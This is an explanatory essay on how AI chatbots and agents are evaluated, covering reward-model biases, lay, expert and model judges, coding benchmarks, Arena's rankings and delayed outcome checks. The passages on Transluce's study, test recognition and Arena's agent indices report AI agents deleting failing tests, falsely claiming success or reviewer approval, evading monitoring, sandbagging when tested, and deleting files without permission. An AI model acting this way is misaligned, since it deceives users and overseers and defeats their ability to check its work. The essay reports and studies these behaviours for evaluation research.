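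Fein and colleagues reduced the length bias by removing a single direction from a reward model's internal activity. The same approach failed for sycophancy. When they took questions that the reward models could answer correctly and added a user's wrong suggestion, the models preferred the wrong answer in 24% to 63% of cases. Any adjustment that reduced agreement with users who were wrong also reduced agreement with users who were right, or caused other problems.

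### Why false confidence escapes correction

Style control can correct only for measured features. Vocabulary variety had a larger effect than bold text in the French votes, but it isn't among the features Arena described in its style and sentiment controls. The effects of omitted features remain in the models' scores, where readers can mistake them for quality.

In the earlier example, model B won 60% of its comparisons only because its errors were more convincing. If the two models also write at the same length and with the same formatting and tone, every style difference is zero, so the correction subtracts nothing and B keeps its whole lead.

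An evaluator could also try to measure confidence, since software can count phrases such as "I'm not sure". Fein and colleagues found that all five reward models they tested gave a higher score to a blunt wrong answer than to the same answer with an expression of doubt. When the researchers added doubt to the correct answer, the models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%.

Confidence is desirable only when an answer is correct, but a correction for confidence adjusts for it either way. Suppose two models sound equally sure of every answer, but one is right 90% of the time and the other 50%. The correction treats them the same, although the second is falsely confident five times as often. If the accurate model is compared with one that hedges every answer, the correction lowers the accurate model's score for confidence that is mostly justified.

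Fein and colleagues got a confidence correction to work inside reward models. After they removed the preference for direct answers, the models still scored directness higher on questions they had ranked correctly, but scored expressions of doubt higher on questions they had ranked incorrectly. This was possible because the reward models contained some information about which answers were correct, which the bias had obscured. Arena's record of a vote contains the two answers and the voter's choice. To penalise only false confidence, Arena would also need to know which of the answers was wrong.

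## Where lay users, experts and model judges disagree

An evaluator who wants to penalise only false confidence needs a judge who can tell which answers are wrong. Experts are candidates because they know more than ordinary voters, and model judges are candidates because they are cheap enough to use on every answer. But replacing voters with either kind of judge avoids circular evaluation only if the new judge catches errors that voters miss.

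### Emotional support

In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) compared how lay and trained raters judge emotional support. They had GPT-5.6 answer 2,991 Reddit posts from people venting or asking for advice. It answered each post three times, once without special instructions, once as a close friend and once as a licensed therapist. Two model judges scored the roughly 9,000 answers for nine behaviours, which fell into three groups.

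Suppose someone writes that a friend cancelled dinner out of selfishness. The reply "That sounds disappointing" soothes the writer, "She may have had a hard week" reframes the event, and "She clearly doesn't respect you" agrees that the friend is to blame.

The friend and therapist versions both soothed more than the default. The friend version also endorsed more and reframed less, while the therapist version reframed more and endorsed less. The friend version agreed with the writer's explanation of events 13 percentage points more often than the therapist version did.

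To find out who notices this, Chi and colleagues had 94 American adults rate 90 of the answers, about three adults per answer. Two annotators from a university counselling programme independently rated 60 of the same answers. The table's second and third columns compare the lay majority's ratings with the ratings on which both annotators agreed.

| Behaviour | Lay majority saw it when it was present | Lay majority saw none when it was absent | Agreement between trained annotators (weighted kappa) | Agreement between lay raters (intraclass correlation) |
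|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soothing | 86% | 59% | 0.80 | 0.29 |
| Reframing | 67% | 80% | 0.69 | 0.27 |
| Endorsing | 60% | 86% | 0.40 | 0.08 |

The 60% comes from 18 of 30 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 42% to 75%. The figure also partly reflects how readily lay raters reported each behaviour. They reported soothing almost everywhere, including where the annotators saw none, but reported endorsement sparingly. Subtracting the false-alarm rate from the correct-detection rate leaves 45 percentage points for soothing, 47 for reframing and 46 for endorsing. By that measure, lay raters could recognise endorsement about as well as the other two behaviours, but needed stronger evidence before reporting it.

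The last two columns use different statistics. Weighted kappa measures agreement beyond chance and penalises large disagreements more than small ones. The intraclass correlation is the share of the variation in individual ratings that comes from real differences between the answers. For a pair of raters, these versions usually give nearly the same number, so comparing them is reasonable. The trained annotators' 0.40 on endorsement has a margin of error from 0.04 to 0.64. Training probably helped, but even trained people often disagreed about when an answer endorses someone's view.

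More lay raters would give steadier averages. If ρ is the reliability of one rater, the average of k raters has a reliability of

kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

If a single rater's reliability (ρ) is 0.08, the average of three raters' scores has a reliability of 0.21, and reaching 0.80 would take 46 raters. But averaging doesn't remove errors that most raters share.

Lay raters also found the three versions almost equally helpful, scoring the default 2.73, the friend 2.87 and the therapist 2.78 on a scale from 0 to 4. A preference win rate would have hidden the difference in how the friend and the therapist treated the writer's account.

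The raters did not necessarily approve something wrong. A person who has been treated badly may need to be told so, and Chi and colleagues did not measure whether any answer did harm. The raters were also judging strangers' problems. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people discussing their own conflicts rated the more agreeable chatbot higher, so the writers of these posts might have preferred the friend.

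### Medical and legal advice

In *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) had 300 people without medical expertise rate medical answers written by either a doctor or a language model. Physicians had sorted the model's answers into high and low accuracy. Participants found the low-accuracy answers about as valid, trustworthy and satisfying as the doctors' answers, and often said they would follow them.

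Participants rated the model's high-accuracy answers above the doctors', so accuracy may have influenced their ratings somewhat. But they also rated bad medical advice as highly as a doctor's. The researchers selected answers by their accuracy, so the study can't show how often people get such advice in practice.

The evidence on legal advice is weaker. *Objection Overruled! Lay People can Distinguish Large Language Models from Lawyers* (Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues, 2024) reports three experiments with 288 people in the UK. In the first two, 178 of them read advice on traffic, planning and property law and rated from 1 to 9 how confident they would feel acting on it. Lawyers wrote half of the advice each person saw, and ChatGPT wrote the other half.

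| Group | People | ChatGPT's advice | Lawyers' advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source hidden, first experiment | 50 | 7.23 | 6.74 |
| Source hidden, second experiment | 78 | 7.08 | 6.82 |
| Source shown | 50 | 7.42 | 7.30 (no significant difference) |

The other 110 people tried to guess who had written each text. They did only slightly better than chance. Given one text from each source, they would have rated the lawyer's as more likely to come from a lawyer 59% of the time.

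ChatGPT's answers averaged 124 words and the lawyers' averaged 170, so a preference for longer answers can't explain these ratings. ChatGPT's answers were harder to read, and Schneiders and colleagues suggest that people may have mistaken complexity for quality.

The study did not check whether any of the advice was correct, so people may have been right to prefer ChatGPT's, but one example gives some reason for doubt. A council had refused someone permission for a metal fence and told them to build a plain timber one. ChatGPT advised them to comply. The lawyer explained that a fence within certain height limits normally needs no permission, whatever its material or colour, unless the building is listed or stands in a conservation area or national park. If the lawyer is right, a person who followed ChatGPT might have given up a fence they were entitled to build.

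### When experts like the same answers

If lay people are easily impressed, we might expect professionals to prefer the professional's answer. In two studies from 2025, they didn't.

In *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?*, Wang, Keedy and colleagues (2025) took 90 questions from Counsel Chat, a public site where licensed therapists answer people's questions, and paired the therapists' answers with answers from ChatGPT, Gemini or Llama. They did not mention AI until the ratings were complete. Both the 150 ordinary users and the 23 licensed therapists found the models' answers clearer, more respectful and more supportive than the therapists'.

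Yet 74% of participants said they would rather see a human therapist if they needed support. The therapists were reluctant to recommend language models for anything beyond general information, often because they worried about incorrect or harmful content. They apparently liked the answers they read but didn't trust the models to keep giving good ones, which is reasonable given that they had seen only three examples.

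Kumar, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *When AI Gives Advice*, asked people who give advice at work, such as teachers, counsellors, fitness coaches and human resources staff, to compare answers to 50 posts from a Reddit forum on self-discipline. These raters ranked answers from both GPT-4o and GPT-5 above the top-voted Reddit replies, and the gap grew when they considered long-term benefit. They also preferred GPT-4o to the newer GPT-5, although they found GPT-4o slightly more sycophantic.

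These results are a problem for critics who hope that expert judgment will correct lay users' votes, but the models were compared with human replies that were easy to beat. The therapists on Counsel Chat were writing on a message board, perhaps in a hurry, and the replies on the self-discipline forum came from the public. Kumar and colleagues also acknowledge that the raters they call experts may not technically be experts.

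The models' answers may simply have been better, or the experts may have responded to the same clarity and warmth as everyone else, since readers can judge the tone of a written answer immediately but see its effects only later. Neither study followed anyone who took the advice, so the ratings can't be used to distinguish between these explanations.

### When experts disagree with one another

Experts can't easily settle a ranking if they want different things. In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) tried to get a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, to predict how each of nine experts had scored business proposals on qualities such as technical validity and market size. Before it had seen any examples, the model gave exactly the same score as one expert 34% of the time, and as another only 2% of the time.

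Lin and colleagues also asked the experts to explain their criteria for scoring proposals. When they added these criteria to a method that edits the model to imitate one expert, accuracy fell for seven of the nine experts. A stronger model might have made better use of the criteria. But the experts may also rely on experience that they can't put into words, or may have worked out their reasons afterwards, so a grading rubric written by experts could leave out some of what guides their judgments.

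Experts can agree and still be wrong. In *Agreement Is Not Quality*, Liu, Esbenshade and colleagues (2026) studied a common research task, labelling texts by topic. Three trained researchers and five language models labelled 2,560 messages that teachers had sent to an AI service, choosing from 72 labels. They measured agreement between two labellers as the number of labels both had used, divided by the number that either had used. If one person chose "assessment" and "reading" and another chose "reading" and "homework", their agreement was one third.

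The researchers' agreement with each other averaged 0.52, compared with 0.30 between researchers and models, from which an evaluator would normally conclude that the models had done worse. Liu and colleagues then gave pairs of label sets to a fourth education researcher, who didn't know who had produced them. This researcher preferred the humans' labels 51.5% of the time and the models' 48.5%, a difference that could easily be chance. For several labels, the first three researchers agreed but the fourth preferred the models' reading.

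This is good evidence that models can disagree with people without being wrong. It is weaker evidence that the models were as good as the researchers, because it depends on one person's preferences. If that person shared a mistaken view with the models, the mistake would have counted in the models' favor.

### GDPval and professional work

In 2025, OpenAI used expert preferences to test models on professional work. *GDPval*, by Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, covers 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, including law, nursing and engineering. People with an average of 14 years' experience wrote and completed the tasks, typically producing a document, a spreadsheet or a set of slides. For 220 of the tasks, other experts in the same occupation compared the human's work with a model's without being told which was which. Each comparison took more than an hour on average.

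These experts have far more time than an Arena voter, and they can open the source files and check calculations. They should catch many errors that Arena voters miss.

In the original test, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 scored highest: experts rated its work as good as or better than the human's in 47.6% of comparisons. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* lists much higher scores for newer models: 84.9% for GPT-5.5, 83.0% for GPT-5.4, 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. All of these figures count a tie as a success for the model, so a model that tied with the human in every comparison would score 100%.

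Appearance still matters to experts. Patwardhan and colleagues found that GPT-5 was better at following instructions and calculating correctly, but Claude Opus 4.1, which did especially well on formatting and layout, came out ahead overall. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025), Claude's win rate was 48% on slides but only 14% on plain text, where GPT-5 reached 22%. Layout may explain only part of the gap between Claude's two rates, because slide and plain-text tasks also differ in other ways.

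In another experiment, GPT-5's win rate rose by 5 percentage points when Patwardhan and colleagues told it to check its work for mistakes and look at images of its pages before submitting them. The instructions were mostly about formatting but also covered correctness, so the experiment can't show how much of the gain came from tidier pages. Still, a client could fairly complain about unreadable slides, and a professional would count them as bad work.

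A win rate also counts a narrow loss the same as a catastrophic one. When other experts reviewed comparisons that GPT-5 had lost, they most often judged its work acceptable but not as good as the human's. They rated about 29% of the losing work as bad or catastrophic, including about 3% that was catastrophic, such as a wrong diagnosis. In about 23% of ratings, they disagreed with the first expert and preferred GPT-5's version.

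Overall, two GDPval experts agreed 71% of the time. A simple model gives an idea of what this implies. Suppose one piece of work is always better, each expert identifies it 82% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. They will then agree when both are right or both are wrong:

0.82² + 0.18² ≈ 0.70

If that is roughly what happened, adding experts would help a lot, because a majority of five would be right about 95% of the time. But experts could also agree 71% of the time if they all overlooked the same flaw and disagreed about matters of taste. The agreement rate alone can't show which is closer to the truth.

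### What model judges notice

Model judges make different choices from people, and sometimes choose the more correct answer when people don't. On the site DSArena, people upload their own data, ask a question about it, and vote on reports from two AI agents. Sun, Huang and colleagues (2026) analysed 2,038 of these votes in *DSArena* and asked three model judges to decide 500 of the same comparisons. Each judge agreed with the human voter about two-thirds of the time.

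| Report chosen | People | Average of the three model judges |
|---|---|---|
| The one with more figures | 69.7% | 56.7% |
| The one with more pages | 68.9% | 57.6% |
| The one whose agent used its tools more often | 60.6% | 67.9% |
| The one with more generated files | 64.9% | 71.7% |

People gave more weight to visual presentation, while the judges' explanations put more emphasis on validation, consistent numbers and whether the statistics supported the conclusions. In one comparison of survival analyses, the user chose the report with the stronger charts, but all three judges chose the other. Two of them noted that it allowed for people whose outcomes weren't yet known, and that it avoided the basic statistical mistake of treating the lack of a significant difference as proof that two groups were the same.

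In 37 comparisons, the three judges agreed that one report had better figures and the other was more correct. Voters chose the more correct report in 40.5% of these cases, while the judges chose it in 68% to 78%. This gap is not strong evidence against the voters, because the judges themselves had decided which report was more correct and would be expected to favor it. With only 37 cases, the voters' 40.5% is also consistent with choosing at random.

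The voters, unlike the judges, also knew what they needed from the reports. Sun and colleagues point out that a judge who rewards every stated limitation may undervalue a report that explains its main finding clearly. A developer could also exploit the judges' preferences by training an agent to run extra checks and save extra files that add nothing to the analysis.

The ranking of the 12 models depended heavily on the judge. Rankings based on the judges' votes correlated at only 0.46 to 0.64 with the ranking based on people's votes on the same comparisons.

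*Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues, 2025), however, found that model judges put style ahead of factual accuracy. Their preferences did not correlate with results on separate tests of safety, knowledge and instruction-following. These judges were older models than the ones in DSArena and mostly judged chat answers, so the two results don't contradict each other. Together they show that evaluators can't assume a model judge will base its preferences on facts just because it can check them.

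Arena's finding that model judges favour their own answers fits earlier research. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) found that the better a model was at recognising its own text, the stronger this preference was. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) found that judges also favour models trained on data generated by the judge or a closely related model. Since many developers train on the output of a few leading models, a judge may be connected in this way to many of the models on a leaderboard.

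This bias doesn't determine every vote. In the survival analysis example, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 chose a report by an OpenAI model over one by another Claude model. Evaluators can reduce the risk by choosing judges from other companies, as Chi and colleagues did when they had Claude and Alibaba's Qwen rate answers from GPT-5.6. Judges from other companies don't remove the errors that language models from different companies share.

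### How a model judge inherits voters' mistakes

Before relying on a model judge, developers usually check how often it agrees with people. For questions of fact, this check can favour the less accurate judge.

Imagine 100 pairs of answers in which exactly one answer is right. Voters choose the right one in 70 pairs and fall for a confident wrong answer in the other 30. An evaluator then tests two model judges against these votes:

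| Judge | Agreement with voters | Right answers chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Always chooses the right answer | 70% | 100% |
| Repeats the voters' choice 90% of the time | 90% | 66% |

The second judge agrees with 63 of the voters' 70 right choices and corrects 3 of their 30 mistakes. It is less accurate than the voters, but an evaluator who looks only at agreement will choose it over a perfect judge. Likewise, the two-thirds agreement in DSArena doesn't show who was wrong in the remaining third.

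Some model judges, such as reward models trained on votes, favor the confident wrong answers that misled voters. A developer who trains a chatbot to score well with such a judge will reward those answers, and new voters are likely to approve them too.

Evaluators can use experts' judgments instead of voters' as the standard. On endorsement, Chi and colleagues' two model judges had agreement of 0.63 and 0.65 with the trained annotators' average rating, compared with 0.41 for the average lay rating. Model judges could therefore apply something close to trained raters' standards to thousands of answers. For GDPval, OpenAI trained a grader to imitate its experts, and the grader agreed with them 66% of the time. Such a judge may catch errors that voters miss, but it will tend to repeat errors that the experts share.

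To find those shared errors, an evaluator has to test the judge on questions whose answers don't come from the experts' or voters' opinions, as Remeli and Hardt did.

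## Checking models against known answers and tests

A check that doesn't rely on votes can reveal trends that votes don't show. In July 2026, Arena compared preference and factuality scores for each company's main models in order of release. Preference scores had risen over time for nearly every company, but only OpenAI's models had also become steadily more factual. The factuality of Google's and Anthropic's models had stayed about the same for a year.

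Voters may have had good reasons to prefer the newer models, such as clearer explanations. But Arena needed its factuality audit to find out that Google's and Anthropic's factuality had hardly changed, because nobody could have learned this from the votes.

### Recording approval and correctness together

A developer can test whether training has made a model's errors more convincing with an experiment much like that of Wen and colleagues:

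1. Choose questions whose correct answers don't depend on the raters' opinions.
2. Have the model answer all of them before training and again afterwards.
3. Show the answers to raters who know neither the correct answer nor which version of the model they are judging. No rater should see both versions' answers to the same question, because one could give away a mistake in the other.
4. Record whether the rater approved each answer and whether it was right.

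The raters should have about as much time and help as the people who will use the model. A false approval rate measured under a three-minute limit may not apply to someone who has an hour.

Suppose a developer does this with 200 questions and gets the following results:

| | Right, before training | Wrong, before training | Right, after training | Wrong, after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 88 | 36 | 80 | 66 |
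| Rejected | 22 | 54 | 20 | 34 |
| Total | 110 | 90 | 100 | 100 |

Raters approved 124 of the 200 answers before training (62%) and 146 afterwards (73%), while accuracy fell from 55% to 50%. Approvals of right answers fell by 8 and approvals of wrong answers rose by 30, but a developer who recorded only total approvals would see a gain of 22.

The false approval rate rose from 40% (36 of 90) to 66% (66 of 100). Users may care more about the share of approved answers that are wrong, which rose from 29% (36 of 124) to 45% (66 of 146). Someone who judges answers as these raters do would now be wrong about nearly half the answers they accept.

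A rise of 26 points in the false approval rate is too large to be chance, since the margin of error is about 14 points either way. Detecting smaller changes takes many more answers. For an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 40% to 45%, the developer would need about 1,500 wrong answers from each version, all judged by people. The developer should also calculate the rate for the questions that both versions got wrong, as Wen and colleagues did, in case the rate rose only because training corrected the easy errors.

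### Where the correct answers come from

The simplest check compares a model's final answer with a known one, but the evaluator still has to decide what to do when the model doesn't answer. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* describes an extreme case. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 refused some questions in tests run by the company Vals AI, which passed those questions to another Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.8. With Opus 4.8's answers included, Fable 5 scored 93% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science problems, and ranked second. With refusals counted as failures, it scored 56% and ranked 94th. Neither score measures Fable 5's knowledge alone, because the first includes another model's answers and the second also depends on how often Fable 5 refused.

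Programmers usually check code with unit tests, which run parts of it and compare the results with the expected ones. In SWE-bench Verified, a model receives a project's code and a description of a problem, then writes a patch, or change to the code. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation, software then checks that the patched code passes tests the old code failed and still passes tests the old code passed. But a program can pass every test and still fail on an untested input, and Wen and colleagues' model learned to write incorrect programs that passed simple tests.

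Formal proofs leave much less room for error, because software checks that each step follows from the previous ones. The main remaining risk is that the formal statement isn't the one people meant. For example, someone who wants a proof that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes might write "two whole numbers" by mistake, and the software would accept a trivial proof.

Planted errors are useful for testing raters because the evaluator knows which mistakes the raters should find, and Wu and Aji used them this way. But these tests may overstate how well raters catch the errors of a model trained on approval. Unlike planted errors, the errors left after such training are disproportionately ones that raters missed.

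Many useful answers have no single correct form, but experts can still list what a good one should contain. In OpenAI's HealthBench, physicians wrote such lists, called rubrics, for medical conversations. A model judge then decides which criteria each answer meets. For example, a rubric for a question about chest pain might include points for telling the person when to call an ambulance. A voter who reads a calm, well-written answer may not notice that this advice is missing.

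Rubrics still depend on opinion, because experts choose the criteria and the model judge has to apply them correctly. But if the experts write the criteria before they read any answers, a persuasive answer can't influence what they look for. *Intelligence Benchmarking*, by the testing company Artificial Analysis, lists HealthBench and HealthBench Professional as additional evaluations outside the company's main index of model intelligence.

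### Testing reward models on votes and correct answers

Before they train a chatbot, developers can also look for convincing errors by testing the reward model. *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges*, by Frick, Li and colleagues, describes Preference Proxy Evaluations, which combines two kinds of data. The first part has 16,038 pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena, each with a person's vote. The second has 2,555 questions with checkable answers and 32 responses to each, for a total of 81,760 responses labelled right or wrong.

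A reward model that scores well on the first part and poorly on the second has learned which answers people prefer but not which are correct.

The 32 responses per question also allow a best-of-n test like the one Gao and colleagues ran, but with known answers in place of a "gold" reward model. A developer can take the response that a reward model scores highest out of 2, 8 or 32 and count how often it is right. If it is right less often when there are more responses to choose from, the reward model scores some kinds of wrong answer above right ones, and stronger optimisation will probably make the chatbot less accurate.

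Frick and colleagues also trained chatbots with RLHF and correlated the reward models' scores on each part of the benchmark with how well the resulting chatbots performed. This is a better test of a benchmark than its agreement with other benchmarks, because developers care about the finished chatbot. But what counts as a good predictor depends on how that chatbot is judged. A reward model that predicts votes should produce a chatbot that wins votes, so a strong correlation between the two would be weak evidence that the chatbot's answers are correct.

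### Training and judging by the same tests

Evaluation is also circular when a developer trains a model on unit tests and then judges it by unit tests. The model learns to write programs that pass tests, and new tests of the same kind will miss the same faults. Replacing votes with tests therefore helps only if the tests measure what the developer wants better than the votes did.

The earlier approval formula can also show how closely a check tracks correctness, if a and f stand for the shares of right and wrong answers that pass it. When accuracy rises by one point, the pass rate rises by a − f points. In the 200-question example, the corresponding rise in approval was only 0.14 points after training. If software accepted every right answer and no wrong ones, the pass rate would rise by a full point. Proof-checking software comes close to this, as long as the formal statement expresses the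 intended claim.

Unit tests fall well short of that standard. *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, compared SWE-bench Verified's tests with the judgement of project maintainers, who decide which changes to add to a project's code. METR recruited four maintainers from three of the benchmark's 12 projects. They reviewed 296 patches from five AI models without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one.

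On average, the models passed the tests on about 56% of the 95 tasks in the study, but the maintainers would have accepted their patches on only about 21%. Part of this gap comes from the maintainers' inconsistency. When METR gave them 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged, they accepted only 68%. METR divided the models' acceptance rates by 68% to allow for this, which reduced the gap from 35 percentage points to 24. Even after the adjustment, roughly half of the patches that passed the tests weren't good enough to merge.

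Some of the rejected patches worked but were wordy or ignored the project's conventions, which a user may not care about. Others didn't fix the problem, or fixed it and broke something else. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests much more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found that more of its passing patches had one of these last two faults. Someone looking only at the benchmark would have counted all these patches as progress.

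The study is good evidence that test scores overstate how much of a model's code is ready to use. It is weaker evidence about what the models could do, because each had only one attempt, while human programmers usually revise their work after review. METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the problems. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and later models may do better.

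METR also found that the models improved 9.6 points a year faster on the tests than in the maintainers' judgement. The difference is not statistically significant by the usual threshold, and it shrinks when only the leading models are included. If confirmed, it would suggest that developers were increasingly putting their efforts into passing tests.

These results are a problem for critics of human evaluation, because here people caught faults that an automatic check had missed. The maintainers were experts who could read all of the code and knew what the project needed. If an evaluator had used tests instead to save the maintainers' time, nobody would have noticed that many of the patches were faulty.

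Tests can also reject good work. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* points out that programmers write tests to confirm one particular change, often after long discussions that the task description leaves out, so a different but valid solution may fail. This seems to be uncommon in SWE-bench Verified, where people had already removed many unsuitable tasks. METR's maintainers reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 tasks, and found a valid patch for only one task. Epoch AI estimates that 5% to 10% of the benchmark's 500 tasks are wrong, ambiguous or impossible.

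### Models that change or recognise tests

A model that can edit the tests can pass more easily by changing them. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), a study for the research organisation Transluce, examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents. In one session, an agent that had to update a project's tests deleted one that kept failing, then reported that it had converted the tests. Running the remaining tests wouldn't have revealed the deletion.

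In about 2% of sessions, an agent seriously misrepresented its success, and in about 2% one seriously evaded monitoring. For example, some agents falsely claimed that a reviewing agent had approved their work. These were ordinary working sessions, so the problem isn't limited to artificial experiments. Developers can prevent the simplest cases by keeping the final tests where the agent can't read or change them.

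Researchers can also judge a model on tests they didn't use to train it. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents devise training methods to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and sycophancy. The agents tried to improve a model's scores on several public benchmarks at once. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents hadn't optimised for, in audits with several exchanges, and on models up to 4.7 times as large.

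Training for a test score can produce improvements that go beyond the test. But Chen, Wen and Kirchner chose failures that public benchmarks already measure. Wrong answers that convince people are harder to study this way, because people have to judge how convincing they are.

Hidden tests don't help if the model has already seen the questions. If a benchmark's answers appear in a model's training data, the model can get a high score by remembering them, and rewording or translating the questions doesn't reliably prevent this. Overly strict tests can sometimes reveal memorisation. If a test requires a function name that isn't in the task description, a model that passes may well have seen the original solution.

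Evaluators can write new questions, but this makes it harder to compare new models with old ones. They also have to replace benchmarks that have become too easy, because a test can't rank models that all get nearly everything right. Remeli and Hardt's study of preference rankings used GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro, which Artificial Analysis now classes as legacy evaluations.

A model may also recognise a new test as a test, as Christiano warned in the Hinton Lectures. Recognising a test doesn't help a model solve a hard mathematics problem, although the model could hide its ability by answering badly on purpose. The problem is much more serious for tests of honesty and safety, because a model may know what a good response looks like but give it only when it thinks someone is checking.

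Suppose a model misreports its work 10% of the time when it doesn't suspect a test and 1% of the time when it does. If it suspects a test in 90% of test cases, the evaluator will measure a rate of

0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 10% = 1.9%

If the model never suspects a test in ordinary use, the true rate there is 10%, about five times the measured rate. According to OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026), the company supplements fixed tests by monitoring models during training and real use, and by running audits that try to provoke bad behaviour. Monitoring real use partly avoids the problem, but the evaluator has no prepared answers and must judge each case from its record.

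### Questions without an answer key

Besides poems, requests without an answer key include jokes, comfort after a loss, and questions about politics or morals on which informed people disagree. Advice about whether to leave a job partly belongs in this group, because the right choice depends on what the person values. GDPval's professional tasks also involve choices of emphasis and layout, which is one reason OpenAI used expert preferences to judge them.

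Rubrics can't fully solve this, because people disagree about what should be in them. For a data set called CoVal, OpenAI asked members of the public to write and rate criteria for model responses. Each prompt has an average of 15.4 criteria, written and rated by an average of 16.7 people. The full version keeps criteria that contradict each other, while a shorter version, CoVal-core, keeps only a small set of highly rated criteria that don't conflict. A grader can apply the shorter list much more consistently, but that is partly because OpenAI has removed some of the disagreement.

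Some requests call for both preference votes and factual checks. Only the person who asks for a weekend itinerary can say whether the plan appeals to them, but an evaluator can check whether the museum it suggests is open on Sunday and whether the train it lists exists. A developer can use both methods, as long as the checks don't count every omitted fact as an error or reward the model for saying very little.

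Arena's factuality ranking does not penalise an answer for making no checkable claims. If only one of two answers makes such claims, the two tie when the claims are mostly true, and the answer making them loses when they are mostly false. Arena relies on the votes, which still make up 75% of the combined score, to penalise unhelpful answers that make no checkable claims.

The weighting is a judgement about how much accuracy should count. Arena says in *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* that a weight of 25% is enough to keep inaccurate models from scoring high, and warns that its fact-checking is "very pedantic" and may not always match what people find useful.

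### Arena's measures of agents' work

Agents make some independent checks easier, because a computer responds to what they do. In June 2026, Arena began ranking agents that search the web, run commands and create files for its visitors (Arena, 2026). It randomly assigns a model to each session and compares how the sessions go, so a model cannot look better merely because people with easier tasks chose it.

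The first ranking averaged the results of five measures:

| Measure | What counts as good performance | Who or what provides the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed success | The user's last click on a task is approval | User |
| Praise versus complaint | The user praises the agent more often than complaining | User |
| Steerability | The user accepts the agent's fix after correcting it | User |
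| Bash recovery | After a failed command, the agent soon runs one that works | Computer |
| Tool hallucination | The agent doesn't call a tool that doesn't exist | Computer |

Three of the five measures still depend on users' approval. That approval is probably better informed than an ordinary Arena vote, because people often have several exchanges with the agent and can try out what it made. Users downloaded more than 50,000 files or workspaces in one week. But a user who asks for a financial model and gets a tidy spreadsheet with a wrong formula may approve it without noticing the error, and Arena will record a confirmed success.

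The other two measures don't depend on the user's opinion, but they cover only a small part of correctness. A command can run without an error and still delete the wrong file. "Tool hallucination" also has a narrow meaning here, since an agent that uses only real tools can still invent facts in its report.

Arena found that agents sometimes leave part of a task unfinished but present it as complete, which it calls "bluffing". If a user doesn't notice and clicks the approval button, the false report raises the agent's score.

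Arena revised the ranking in November 2026. Arena's *Coding Index* (2026) measures task completion, praise versus complaint, steerability and the reliability of commands. On 22 November, it covered 1,064,228 sessions and 69 models. Claude Fable 5.2 led the index by 107 points but came second on task completion, 8 points behind Claude Sonnet 5.5. Its overall lead must therefore come from the other measures, two of which depend on how users react.

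The Arena Alignment Index, launched in October 2026, is a more direct attempt to find failures that users may miss. According to Arena's *Product Changelog* (2026), it measures unauthorized actions, false attribution and deceptive completion. The first edition compared 27 models across 90,000 real sessions. Arena found that newer models generally did better, but even leading models sometimes deleted files without permission or claimed to have run checks that they hadn't.

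An evaluator can check a claim like this against the session's record. If an agent reports that it ran the tests but the record contains no such command, the claim is false even if the user was happy with the result. Preference votes don't provide this kind of evidence. Some decisions still require judgement, such as whether "clean up this folder" gives an agent permission to delete old drafts. People could hardly have read all 90,000 sessions closely, so language models probably did much of the labelling. Arena would need to test their labels against careful human reviews.

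Arena has also used AI agents to judge finished applications by opening them and using them as a person would. In a November 2026 Arena report, a model trained only on these agents' verdicts gained 50 Arena points. This suggests that voters reward applications that work, at least well enough for an agent to use. It is some of the better evidence that votes and practical tests can agree, but it doesn't show that the agents or the voters would notice a rare bug or a security hole.

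Arena introduced AutoEval in July 2026 to score new models before enough people have voted on them. It replaces the voters with a reward model trained on millions of earlier votes, then calculates the ranking in the usual way. This makes the score even further removed from an outside check. AutoEval may predict the eventual ranking well, but a developer who tunes a model to raise its AutoEval score is optimising for predicted approval, as in RLHF.

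## Judging answers by what happens later

In a delayed outcome check, evaluators judge an answer by what happened after someone relied on it, such as whether a tap stopped leaking. They can also use it for questions that have no answer key, such as how to deal with a difficult manager.

In *RLHS*, Liang and colleagues explain that waiting helps because a user who has just read an answer can only predict how things will turn out, and the answer has influenced that prediction. They call the benefit the user expects the foresight value, and the benefit given the actual facts the hindsight value.

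Take a customer who needs a television with an 8K screen. Say that buying one with that feature is worth 1 and buying one without it is worth −1. The assistant falsely claims that a certain television has it, and the customer is now 90% sure. The foresight value of buying it is

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8

A more convincing lie that leaves the customer 99% sure raises this to 0.98. The hindsight value is −1 in both cases, because the assistant's wording can affect whether the customer buys the television but not which screen it has. Training on immediate approval therefore rewards the more convincing lie, unlike training on the outcome.

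Evaluators can get this later evidence by asking the same users again once they know the result, by measuring the result directly, or by simulating the consequences and showing them to a rater.

### Asking the same user again

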